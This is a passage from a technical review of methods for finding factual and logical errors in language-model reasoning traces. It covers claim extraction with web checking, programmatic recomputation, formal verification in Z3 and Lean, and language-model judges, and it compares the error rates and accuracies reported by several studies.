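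The third stage removes restatements of the question. Reasoning models often begin by repeating what the user asked, and counting those repetitions would fill the list with claims that are easy to get right and lower the error rate. Gekhman and colleagues remove a fact only if the question already states everything in it. This filter misses errors that the trace repeats from the question. If a user asked about Curie's second physics prize, which doesn't exist, the trace could repeat the mistake and the pipeline would delete it before checking it.

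Gekhman and colleagues also remove statements that give away the answer. They run this filter twice, once with the correct answer and once with the model's answer. In the Curie trace, it would delete the claim that she was 44 when she received the prize. They keep facts that mention the answer in another context. The study found that traces with false facts reach the right answer less often. Without the filter, a wrong answer would count as a false fact, and this finding would be true by definition.

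None of these stages handles doubt or retraction well. Atmakuru and Goyal reproduce a trace about the island that separates the two largest waterfalls at Niagara. The model writes that these are "probably the Horseshoe and the Bridal Veil Falls", then writes "No wait" and replaces the second with the American Falls. An extractor could easily turn the first attempt into the claim "The two largest waterfalls at Niagara are the Horseshoe Falls and the Bridal Veil Falls", dropping both the "probably" and the correction. Gekhman and colleagues' extraction instructions do not mention hedged or retracted statements, so their list may contain both versions as separate facts, one false and one true. Reporting retracted errors separately requires recording which sentence each claim came from and whether a later sentence withdraws it.

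### Searching and judging

The pipelines also search in different ways. Gekhman and colleagues send each fact to Gemini-2.5-Flash in a separate call with web search. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* uses Loki, an open-source fact-checking program that breaks a step into small queries, searches the web, and sorts the evidence into supporting, refuting and irrelevant. Xu and colleagues search a fixed collection of documents, using the original question and each claim as separate queries. They keep the top three documents for each query and remove duplicates. A correction model then compares the whole paragraph with the pooled documents, without judging each claim separately.

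In the Curie trace, for example, the question was how old Marie Curie was when she received her second Nobel Prize. The first two sentences of the trace are "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867" and "Her second Nobel Prize, for physics, came in 1911." Both assert something, so both pass the first stage. The extractor replaces "her" with Curie's name and might produce five claims.

| Claim | Result | Verdict |
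|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Kraków. | the Nobel Prize website gives Warsaw | false |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | the same page agrees | true |
| Marie Curie received a second Nobel Prize. | already in the question | removed |
| Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize was for physics. | the website gives chemistry | false |
| Marie Curie received her second Nobel Prize in 1911. | the website agrees | true |

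The last stage combines the verdicts. Two of the four remaining claims are false, both sentences contain a false claim, and the trace as a whole counts as erroneous. If sentence 3 were also included, it would add the true claim that the prize was for chemistry, but the false claim about physics would still be on the list.

This result depends on the extractor splitting each sentence. If it had kept "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867" as one claim, the search would have found evidence both for and against it. Gekhman and colleagues instruct their checker to label a fact correct if it finds supporting evidence and incorrect if it finds contradicting evidence, so the label for a half-true sentence depends on how the model applies those instructions. Atmakuru and Goyal's web check counts partially true claims as true. Under that rule, a pipeline that didn't split sentences would report no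 errors in either sentence.

### Claims that the search cannot settle

Some searches return nothing useful, and others return pages that disagree. The error rate then depends on whether undecided claims count as true, count as errors or are excluded, as with the two unsettled claims in the Curie trace.

The four pipelines use different rules for claims the evidence doesn't settle. Atmakuru and Goyal tell their web checker to mark vague or unverifiable claims as true, because they wanted to collect only statements that were certainly false. Xu and colleagues leave a paragraph unchanged when the documents contain nothing relevant, which also lets unverified claims stand. *When the Chain Breaks* flags a step as a factual error if the evidence is missing or conflicting. This rule is meant to miss as few errors as possible, and it relies on the user to review the evidence on screen.

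Gekhman and colleagues use a checker that can return four verdicts: correct, incorrect, "illegal" for a fact that makes no sense without more context, and "unknown" for inconclusive evidence. The last two count as abstentions. If the checker finds no evidence at all, it is instructed to call the fact incorrect rather than abstain.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule can change a result. Suppose 1,000 traces contain ten claims each, and each claim independently has an 85% chance of being supported, a 5% chance of being refuted and a 10% chance of remaining undecided. If each claim has probability q of counting as an error, the share of traces with at least one error is 1 − (1 − q)^10. The searches and the evidence are the same in every row of the table.

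| Rule for undecided claims | Used by | Traces with an error |
|---|---|---|
| count as true | Atmakuru and Goyal in their web check; Xu and colleagues | 401 of 1,000 (40%) |
| count as errors | *When the Chain Breaks* | 803 of 1,000 (80%) |
| discard the whole trace | Gekhman and colleagues, for abstentions | 152 of 349 (44%) |

The true share of traces that contain a falsehood depends on how many of the undecided claims are false. Jacovi and colleagues re-examined a set of unsupported steps and found that about half were false. If the same proportion of undecided claims were false in the invented example, 65% of the traces would contain a falsehood, and all three rules would give estimates far from that figure.

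Discarding every trace that contains an undecided claim removes more data than the other options. In the example, it removes 651 of the 1,000 traces, including 249 in which the checker had already refuted a claim. Longer traces are also more likely to be discarded, although they have more opportunities to go wrong. A trace with three claims has a 73% chance of being kept, while one with 20 claims has a 12% chance. Undecided claims probably cluster in traces about obscure subjects, so a real pipeline would lose fewer traces than this, but the lost traces would be about the subjects on which models are most likely to invent things.

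The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* found 80.1% of the sentences that annotators had marked as wrong, but only 30.6% of its flags were justified. GPT-5, given a simple yes-or-no instruction for each sentence, found 65.8%, and 43.2% of its flags were justified. These averages over the 13 traces combine factual errors with logical ones, which a separate part of the tool detects. The researchers did not measure how many false alarms came from missing evidence. Some of the 16 people who tried the tool asked for finer distinctions between kinds of error, such as "evidence missing" and "evidence contradicting".

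Giving the reasoning model an undecided verdict can also do harm. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues inserted summaries of the retrieved documents into the trace. When the search found nothing, the summary often included a statement that the documents contained no useful information. The reasoning model then sometimes treated the question as unsolvable and stopped exploring, even though it might have been able to answer.

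### An audit of up to 200,000 traces

Gekhman and colleagues ran their pipeline on two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up collection of difficult factual questions. The other came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from templates, of which the researchers used four: which company makes a product, which music label represents an artist, who wrote a work, and whom a person married. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered each question 100 times with reasoning on. The same model then checked every extracted fact using web search.

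The researchers discarded traces that contained no facts or in which the checker had abstained. They called a remaining trace clean if every fact in it was correct and hallucinated if at least one was incorrect. For 975 questions in the first set and 961 in the second, at least one of the 100 traces was clean. So a model that invents something in one attempt at a question will usually produce a clean trace in at least one other.

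The paper tests the checker on ten facts it had labelled correct and ten it had labelled incorrect. All 20 labels were right, and the paper puts the accuracy at about 100%. The sample is too small to support such a precise figure. If a quarter of all the "incorrect" labels were mistaken, a sample of ten would still contain no mistakes about 6% of the time. The test also covered only the final labels, so it does not measure how many claims the extractor missed, and it left out the facts on which the checker abstained.

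Another reason to want a larger test is that missing evidence counts as "incorrect", so for an obscure question, a true but poorly documented fact would get the same label as an invented one. None of the ten "incorrect" facts was such a case, so these cases may be rare, but ten facts are too few to rule out a share of one in five. Using the same model to write the trace and check it also carries some risk. The search results give the model information it didn't have when it wrote the trace, but where they are ambiguous, it may repeat the same error.

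The discarded traces limit how well the audit can measure the frequency of false facts. Gekhman and colleagues do not report how many traces they removed, or what share of the remaining ones contained a false fact. They wanted to compare clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, so a smaller set with reliable labels was a sensible choice. Estimating how often Gemini-2.5-Flash invents facts while reasoning would require counting the traces removed at each stage and keeping those in which the checker refuted one fact and abstained on another.

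### Rates for individual sentences

Atmakuru and Goyal report high rates. They took 200 traces with correct final answers from each of six open models on each of two datasets, and had a language model label every sentence. The datasets were TriviaQA, which contains general trivia questions, and QuALITY, which contains questions about stories and articles. The models had been trained on the QuALITY texts, but when answering they were given only the title, the author and the question.

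| Model | QuALITY: sentences | QuALITY: judged false | TriviaQA: sentences | TriviaQA: judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 408 | 50.2% | 2,287 | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 478 | 50.8% | 2,620 | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 575 | 43.8% | 2,642 | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 515 | 48.5% | 2,411 | 28.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 549 | 53.7% | 2,514 | 38.9% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 574 | 54.9% | 1,791 | 46.2% |

The judge found a false claim in 27% to 55% of the sentences, even though every trace ended in the right answer. Traces had two or three sentences each on QuALITY and nine to thirteen on TriviaQA. On average, three to five sentences in each TriviaQA trace were false according to the judge.

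For QuALITY, the judge had the full article and labelled a sentence as hallucinated if the article did not support it. Some of those sentences may be reasonable interpretations that the article never states outright. For TriviaQA, the judge had no article and relied on its own memory, because searching the web for every sentence would have cost too much. The right-hand column therefore shows how often one language model disagreed with another. The judge could have labelled true sentences as hallucinated or missed false ones, particularly when they involved obscure names and dates.

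The paper describes several manual checks, but they all concern a separate procedure that Atmakuru and Goyal used to collect false facts for their memorisation experiments, not the sentence labels. For each TriviaQA trace, they told a model to identify three distinct false facts that had been central to the answer. A model that follows this instruction will name three even if everything in the trace is true. A second call then checked the three candidates on the web and kept only those that were definitely wrong. If all three were true, the researchers dropped the trace. One of them later checked 200 of the surviving facts by hand and found that 98% were false.

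This second procedure is much more trustworthy about individual facts, but it cannot produce a rate. It looks for at most three errors per trace, and because it is instructed to find them, the number of candidates is meaningless. The sentence labels do produce a rate, but nobody validated them, and the 98% is not evidence for the percentages in the table.

The choice of traces may also have raised the rates. The researchers took the 200 traces from those they had used to build their collection of false facts. They had already excluded questions that a model always or never answered correctly, so the remaining questions lie near the edge of what the model knows. The paper does not make clear whether they sampled only traces that had yielded a confirmed false fact. If they did, every TriviaQA trace in the sample must contain at least one. The paper also does not say whether the sentence counts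 include sentences with no factual content, which the judge could label separately. If they do, the share of false sentences among those that assert something is higher than the table suggests. The judge's instructions also make no exception for retracted statements, so the first attempt in the Niagara trace could count as a false sentence.

Comparisons between the models are somewhat safer because the judge used the same instructions for all of them. On TriviaQA, the share of false sentences falls from 41.9% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 26.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The questions differ from model to model, but a larger model's borderline questions are probably harder, which would tend to reduce this drop. The differences are smaller on QuALITY, perhaps because all six models had to recall details of stories they had seen only a few times.

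### Lost context, weak evidence and cost

Extracting a claim from its paragraph can change whether it is true. Suppose a trace contains the wrong name for a film's director, followed by "he was born in 1947", which is the named man's real year of birth. The claim is true if the extractor replaces "he" with the man's name, but false if it writes "the director of the film". Both are fair readings of the sentence, and extraction instructions rarely specify which to prefer. An extractor may just as easily drop a condition and list a supposition as a claim.

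An early error can also misdirect later searches. Xu and colleagues discuss a question that asks when the director of the film *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The model named David Zucker, but the director was Melanie Mayron. When the researchers ran the check on the finished trace, it corrected the name but did not retrieve Mayron's date of birth, probably because the claims used as search queries were about the wrong person, so the answer was still wrong. When they ran it after each paragraph, it corrected the name first, and a later search found the date. A pipeline that checks finished traces claim by claim has the same problem, and may report a claim that depends on an earlier error as undecided when it is false.

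Evidence that looks relevant can also be misleading. One of the mathematical traces in *When the Chain Breaks* includes the correct claim that any sum of consecutive integers equals the difference between two triangular numbers. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6. But the search returned a related statement that was not equivalent, and the checker treated it as a refutation. The tool then flagged a run of 18 steps, because it passes an error on to every step that depends on it. In that trace it caught every real error, but only 8% of its flags were justified. Across all 13 traces, 44% of the false alarms were passed on from earlier steps in this way.

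Obscure facts cause a more systematic bias. A model that recalls many little-known details will produce more claims that no search can confirm. Counting these claims as errors makes that model look unreliable, while counting them as true makes a model that invents such details look better than it should. The bias can affect comparisons between models as well as the overall rate. The only remedy is to report undecided claims separately and have people examine a sample of them.

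Search results sometimes make a model less accurate. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 people, places and things with and without web search. Without search, 150 descriptions scored high for factual accuracy, and 48 of these scored lower when the model had to use search results. Of the 350 weaker descriptions, 154 improved. Writing a description is a different task from checking a claim, but a checker reads the same kind of pages and can be misled in the same way. Sources can also conflict, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool uses a single knowledge base and has no method for resolving disagreements between several.

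Checking claims against sources is cheap for short traces but can be expensive for long ones. Atmakuru and Goyal spent about 35 dollars on each TriviaQA collection, which contained between 552 and 1,003 false facts. That is roughly 3 to 6 cents per fact, including the quiz question they wrote about it, or at most about 2 cents for each of the three candidates. An average QwQ-32B mathematics trace has 456 segments. If 58% of them were verifiable, as in the sample from *When the Chain Breaks*, a full check would need about 260 searches and could cost up to 5 dollars per trace, even without splitting the segments into smaller claims. At that rate, checking 200,000 traces would cost about a million dollars. Most of the money would go on statements such as "so x must be even", which a web search is the wrong way to check.

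## Calculations and logical steps checked by program

A program can check a statement such as "so x must be even" without searching for evidence, so the result does not depend on what is on the web. Checking plain arithmetic this way takes almost no compute. However, each statement must first be converted into a form the program can read, and most errors in these methods come from that conversion.

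### Recomputing an equation

The simplest checker looks for an expression followed by an equals sign and a result. It computes the expression and compares its answer with the stated result. For example, it rejects "17 × 23 = 381" because the product is 391.

The comparison needs a tolerance because traces contain rounded results. "10 ÷ 3 = 3.33" is acceptable although the two sides differ by about 0.003. A sensible rule is to allow half a unit in the last printed digit, which is 0.005 here. A percentage tolerance is riskier because a 3% limit would accept 381 when the correct answer is 391, an error of 2.6%. The half-unit rule causes false alarms, however. In "3.33 × 300 = 1,000", the result probably comes from the unrounded value of 10 ÷ 3, but the checker would compute 999 and flag the step.

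A checker that ignores units accepts "60 km/h × 90 minutes = 5,400 km" because 60 × 90 is 5,400. But 90 minutes is 1.5 hours, so the distance is 90 km. A program that converts units before multiplying would catch this mistake, though it would still accept a calculation that used the speed of the wrong train.

Checkers also need a way to give no verdict. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses SymPy, an open-source library for symbolic mathematics, to check numerical claims in proofs. The check takes only equations and comparisons without variables or words, and returns "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

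### Correct arithmetic with the wrong inputs

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* how much recomputation can miss. They trained small language models on word problems with error-free worked solutions. The program that generated each problem also recorded which quantities each step should use.

In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of organs per manatee is the glands plus the ilea. A step that adds the manatees to the ilea is wrong, even though its arithmetic is correct and it gets the same number. The sum in the trace is 16 because these problems keep only the remainder after division by 23, so an ordinary calculator-style checker would flag every line like 21 + 18 = 16.

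The researchers' program checks whether each name is defined before its first use, whether each step uses exactly the prescribed inputs, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends with the requested quantity. On problems with 15 operations, the most the models had seen in training, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376).

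| First kind of fault found | Invalid traces with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| the program could not parse the trace | 352 |
| a name used too early, undefined or defined twice | 14 |
| wrong arithmetic | 0 |
| wrong inputs to a step | 377 |
| other mismatch with the problem | 7 |

Recomputing the equations would have found no errors in the 398 traces that the program could parse. In 234 of the 377 traces with wrong inputs, the answer was still correct because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or led to the same result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Such coincidences are unusually common when only 23 values are possible, so the 31.6% is weak evidence about ordinary mathematics.

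The program does not test whether a step combines its inputs with the right operation, and 109 traces at the hardest level passed every check but ended in a wrong answer.

### Puzzle traces with a known solution

Those models wrote in a fixed format, which reasoning models normally don't. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, studied free-form traces, but on logic puzzles, where a program has the solution. They tested models on 21 kinds of puzzle and analysed traces for one of them, Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. The traces came from three open models: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.

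Language models still interpret the trace. One call determines whether the trace numbers its rows from 0 or from 1, since a mistake would shift every claim about a cell. Fixed text patterns then pick out claims in standard forms, and GPT-5.2 fills in missing details. GPT-5.2 also extracts claims without the patterns. The pipeline merges the two lists and drops claims that the surrounding text does not support. For each remaining claim, GPT-5-mini looks for a puzzle rule that the trace used to derive the claim from earlier ones. If it finds none, the claim counts as stated without derivation.

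The program then compares each claim about a cell's content with the solution, and each claim about a clue with the clues. It skips claims about the partly filled grid, such as "There is already a 4 in column 5" in a Sudoku, because the researchers found it hard to track the grid reliably through a trace. These skipped claims averaged less than 15% of the total for every model and grid size. A false claim does not count as an error if the trace explicitly uses it to reach a contradiction.

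In 35 traces that solved the puzzle, 90% of the claims were correct, compared with 78% in 10 traces that failed. Some of the wrong claims in the successful traces were presumably tents that the model put in the wrong cell and later moved. The first error came earlier in the failed traces, at 18% of the depth of the chain of deductions, compared with 37% in the successful ones. Ten failed traces from a single puzzle are too few for a precise comparison.

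The program does not check whether a claim follows from the earlier ones, so a lucky guess about a cell counts as correct. Judging whether a claim follows depends on the rules GPT-5-mini identified. The researchers inspected 200 of these rule applications by hand and found 151 fully correct. Most of the others lacked a premise. The list of claims also varies somewhat between extractions. When the researchers extracted claims from the same trace three times, the lists overlapped by 79% to 98% on average, depending on which model had written the trace.

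### Wrong operations and wrongly written results

In algebra, a trace can choose the right operation but write down the wrong result, or the reverse. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) scores operations and results separately. One of its problems is −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122, whose solution is x = 10. The trace below uses the correct operations, but its equations contain mistakes invented for this example.

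| Operation | Written equation | Follows from the previous written equation | Follows from the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract 10 from both sides | −4(2x + 13) = −132 | yes | yes |
| divide both sides by −4 | 2x + 13 = 32 | no | no |
| subtract 13 from both sides | 2x = 19 | yes | no |
| divide both sides by 2 | x = 10 | no | yes |

The second equation should be 2x + 13 = 33. The third equation follows correctly from the mistaken one, and the fourth equation no longer contains the mistake. SymPy can make both comparisons. The third column shows where a new error occurs, and the fourth column shows whether the trace is correct at that point. A checker that used only the third column would flag the final equation even though it is correct.

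To score the operations, the program ignores the written equations, starts from the original problem, and applies the operations in order. The derivation counts as correct if this produces the solution and the model's final answer is right. This trace passes, although two of its equations are false. The trace would have failed if the second operation had been "divide both sides by 4".

The researchers fine-tuned several versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The version that wrote an equation after every operation got 97.3% of answers right, and none of its correct answers came with wrong operations. The version that only listed operations got 58.7% right, barely more than the 56.4% of a version that answered without any reasoning, and 16.6% of its correct answers came with wrong operations. The researchers also replaced some operations with random ones, which the model then had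 to undo. The share of correct answers with wrong operations rose to as much as 35% for the version that only listed operations and stayed at or below 3% for the version that wrote equations.

Replaying operations works here because the models choose them from a small set of phrases. The score applies to the whole derivation, so it does not identify which operation went wrong.

### Steps translated into a formal language

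Before a program can check steps written in ordinary sentences, a language model has to translate each one into a formal language, in which a statement has exactly one meaning. A solver such as Z3 can then test whether the statement follows from earlier ones, or a proof assistant such as Lean can check that every inference in a proof of it is valid.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses the Z3 solver to check reasoning about law, biomedicine and small sets of invented rules. For each step, the solver tests whether earlier statements contradict it, and then whether they imply it. If they do neither, a language model proposes further premises from the supplied text or from common sense, and the solver tests the step again. A step can fail because it is contradicted, because no suitable premise supports it, or because the system cannot translate it into formal logic.

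In an example from Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, and one step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver cannot derive this from the birth year alone, so the language model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The step then passes. If the step were "at most 15" instead, the solver would find it unsupported. Feng and colleagues say it would contradict the premise, but a 14-year-old satisfies both limits, so the solver would also need a lower limit on Charlie's age to find a contradiction.

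The solver's literalness helps find gaps. In the Curie trace, recomputation confirms that 1911 − 1867 = 44, but a solver could not derive "so she was 44" without her birthday and the date of the prize. But this literalness does not protect against false premises. From "Curie was born in Kraków" and "Kraków is in Poland", a solver would correctly derive that she was born in Poland. Feng and colleagues use a model judge to screen premises, and acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that the premises or the original reasoning are correct. The method proves only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises.

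The system passed a minority of traces on all three datasets. The last column below follows from the paper's totals.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Correct answers among passing traces | Correct answers among failing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (invented rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

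A pass helps predict whether the final answer is correct on the invented rules, but makes little difference in biomedicine. These figures compare the verdicts with final answers, so they do not measure how many of the rejected steps were faulty. The most common reason for failure was missing support, which can mean either that the model made something up or that the system failed to find the premise.

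*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translates mathematical steps into Lean. If a step transforms an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one the statement to prove. A language model trained to write proofs then tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. It proved 81.2% of a collection of 30,809 translated statements. That rate excludes steps that never reached the prover. Some need no proof because they only repeat or summarise something. The translator fails on others, particularly in geometry and combinatorics, which can be hard to express in Lean.

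When the prover finds no proof, the step may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore feed the sequence of outcomes to a small neural network that scores the whole solution, rather than treating a missing proof as an error. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a related "coverage cliff" in systems that choose between candidate answers by trying to prove them. The choice is accurate when proofs cover most of the sampled answers but unreliable otherwise.

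Wang, Wu and colleagues get clearer evidence of error by trying to prove that a suspicious step is false. Their system marks the step as refuted only if it proves the opposite or finds a counterexample. A wrong translation can still make the system refute a correct step. Suppose a proof says, "n is even and greater than 2, so n is not prime." If the translation drops "greater than 2", the number 2 becomes a counterexample.

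To prevent this, a language model scores each translation from 0 to 1 on its premises, its conclusion and its overall meaning:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

Losing one of the two premises in the example would reduce the first score to 0.5. If the other two scores stayed at 1, the total would fall to 0.71. The system rewrites translations that score too low and returns "inconclusive" if it cannot fix them.

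The researchers tested the system on 350 proofs of olympiad-style problems, in which experts had marked the first wrong step, if any. A verdict counted as exact if it named that step or correctly found no error.

| Method, using GPT-5.4 | Exact verdicts |
|---|---|
| full system | 81.4% |
| without formal and numerical checks | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 judging the original proof directly | 72.3% |
| full system without the faithfulness filter | 70.9% |
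| full system without splitting steps into smaller ones | 60.9% |

The formal and numerical checks added eight percentage points, but without the filter the system did slightly worse than with no such checks. Splitting the steps mattered even more. If a step argues from a to b and then from b to c, a prover may derive c from a another way and never test the faulty inference. The full system still gave the wrong verdict on 65 of the 350 proofs.

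*HERMES* (2025) tests the translation by turning the Lean statement back into ordinary language and asking a language model whether it matches the original step. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a model writes each sentence of a proof together with the corresponding Lean step, so an error in the Lean code can be traced to exactly one sentence. A second model checks that the words and the code express the same mathematics. This produces labelled proofs for training other detectors, but a trace written only in words still needs translating into Lean.

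## Language models judging another model's reasoning

A language model can check a reasoning trace directly, without translating it into a formal language or extracting claims to look up. This makes it the easiest detector to apply to a new subject. But the judge may fail to notice the same errors as the model that wrote the trace, and its verdict can depend on things other than the reasoning, especially whether the final answer looks right.

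### Ways of asking

In the simplest set-up, one prompt contains the problem, the whole trace with numbered steps, and a definition of an error. Yeadon and colleagues asked their judges to say whether any step was wrong, give the number of the first wrong step, rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and name the error in one sentence.

The alternative is to call the judge once per step and show it only the trace so far. The judge then examines each step separately, but each call adds a chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 18% of error-free traces with ten steps and 95% of those with 150.

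The evidence conflicts on whether a judge should assess a whole solution at once or one step at a time. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared the two methods on ProcessBench, whose solutions average fewer than eight steps. Judging one step at a time raised the score of the open model QwQ-32B from 74.5 to 79.3. Some of that gain came from the extra computation, since a majority vote over eight readings of the whole solution scored 76.8. On physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues found that judging the whole trace worked slightly better. Their eight judges had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.637 on whole traces and 0.614 step by step.

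A prompt can also list the kinds of error to look for. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a list together with step-by-step judging on solutions to 204 competition problems. The list covered guesses, circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and other logical fallacies. The judge models are now old, but each row in the table still shows how much the set-up contributes. The scores are F1 for identifying unsound solutions.

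| Judge | Whole solution, no list | One step at a time, no list | Whole solution, list | One step at a time, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 68.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 75.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

The list raised every judge's score on whole solutions by 4 to 14 points, much as the GRACE categories helped the judges that Pham and colleagues tested. It directs the judge's attention and also shows what the annotators counted as an error. For example, a judge without the list could reasonably pass a lucky guess, because the guess may contain no false statement.

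These F1 scores also make a judge that rejects nearly everything look better than it is, because most of the solutions were unsound. On the 62 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, three of the set-ups scored 97.52. That score requires 59 correct flags and three mistakes, which account for all 62 problems, so none of the three set-ups correctly passed a sound solution.

A model can also judge its own trace. In *SAFE* (unrelated to the Lean-based *Safe*), Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had models answer questions from supplied passages, one step at a time. When each model checked its own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. A separate judge raised accuracy by 8.8 points on average. It checked for four kinds of error in a fixed order: a broken chain of steps, a detail missing from the passages, a wrong relation between two things, and a chain that ends in the wrong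 answer. That judge had been trained on about 11,500 examples, so the gain may not come solely from using a separate model.

The remaining choice is whether to give the judge the correct answer. Test problems usually come with one, and including it seems harmless.

### The physics traces and their labels

Yeadon and colleagues took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for current models. They kept physics questions that needed no image, had a single exact answer and required several steps of reasoning. They then removed those that turned out to be ill-posed or to have more than one defensible answer, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question, giving 237 traces with no planted errors. The prompt asked for numbered steps, and the faulty traces had a median of 10 to 12.5 steps, so they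 are much shorter and tidier than the text a reasoning model produces while working towards an answer.

Each trace needed two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for which step, if any, contained the first false claim. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, two language models debated the labels for all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled each trace independently, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing the whole exchange. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

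The physicists and the models agreed on the final answer for 95.6% of the traces they both covered, and on whether the trace contained an error for 79.3%. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. In the pilot, agreement was also much higher on whether an error existed (0.859) than on the exact step (0.434). A judge that names the labelled step half the time therefore agrees with the labels about as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

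Of the 237 traces, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer with an error in the reasoning. Unsupported but plausible claims and missing proofs did not count as errors. The researchers sorted the 24 by how the error affected the argument.

| Role of the error | Traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| in an abandoned line of thought, or later repaired | 8 | a matrix first has rank one, then the correct rank several steps later |
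| in a side claim that the answer does not need | 7 | a wrong description of a wave's phase, where the question asks for its amplitude |
| a numerical or algebraic slip that leaves the result unchanged | 7 | the same extra factor enters twice and cancels |
| in the argument for the answer | 2 | see below |

One of the last two questions asked how a mute changes a violin, including whether a particular resonance frequency moves up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. In the other question, the model had to count the values below 14 in a series. It wrongly claimed that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two relevant values were about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

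The correct answer therefore depended on a faulty argument in only two of the 237 traces. Lee and colleagues similarly found that about four-fifths of erroneous steps never connect to the final answer. If a judge misses one of the 24 errors, it is usually one that did not affect the answer.

### Eight judges without the answer

The judges first received only the question and the trace. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not take part because they had helped make the labels.

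| Judge | Traces flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.6% | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.0% | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.4% | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.3% | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 23.2% | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 |
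| Fable 5 | 35.0% | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash found more errors than any other judge, but only because it flagged almost every trace. The three judges at the top of the table did little better than chance. Kimi K3 ran with little reasoning to save money, so its results probably understate what it can do. Fable 5 missed more than a quarter of the faulty traces but raised very few false alarms.

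The judges did worse on traces with correct answers, where only the reasoning can reveal an error. The paper's figures imply that the eight judges flagged, on average, about 12 of the 24 faulty traces and 45 of the 130 clean ones, so only about one flag in five was justified.

### What the correct answer adds

Adding the correct answer to the prompt raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.712 when the prompt described the answer as an unverified suggestion, and to 0.796 when it described the answer as known to be correct. In the latter case, sensitivity rose from 0.619 to 0.836 and specificity from 0.655 to 0.757, so the judges were not just flagging more traces.

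Almost all of the improvement in finding errors came from traces with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 0.299. For the 24 traces with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, the share flagged fell by 0.083, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.196 to a rise of 0.030. So there is no evidence that the judges improved on these traces, though the fall could be due to chance. The prompt had warned the judges that a solution with a correct answer can still contain a false step.

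When a trace's final answer is wrong, a program can detect an error by comparing that answer with the correct one, without reading the steps. A program that did only this would flag all 83 wrong-answer traces and no others, for a sensitivity of 0.776, perfect specificity and a balanced accuracy of 0.888. Its balanced accuracy would be higher than that of any judge in the table, but it would miss all 24 errors in traces with correct answers and could not identify which step was wrong. Knowing the correct answer also nearly eliminated the difference between weak and strong judges on wrong-answer traces, of which Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2% and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%.

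In another condition, the judges gave a verdict before seeing the answer and could revise it afterward. They newly flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the faulty traces with correct answers. They also withdrew some justified flags once they saw that the answer was right.

### False answers marked "known correct"

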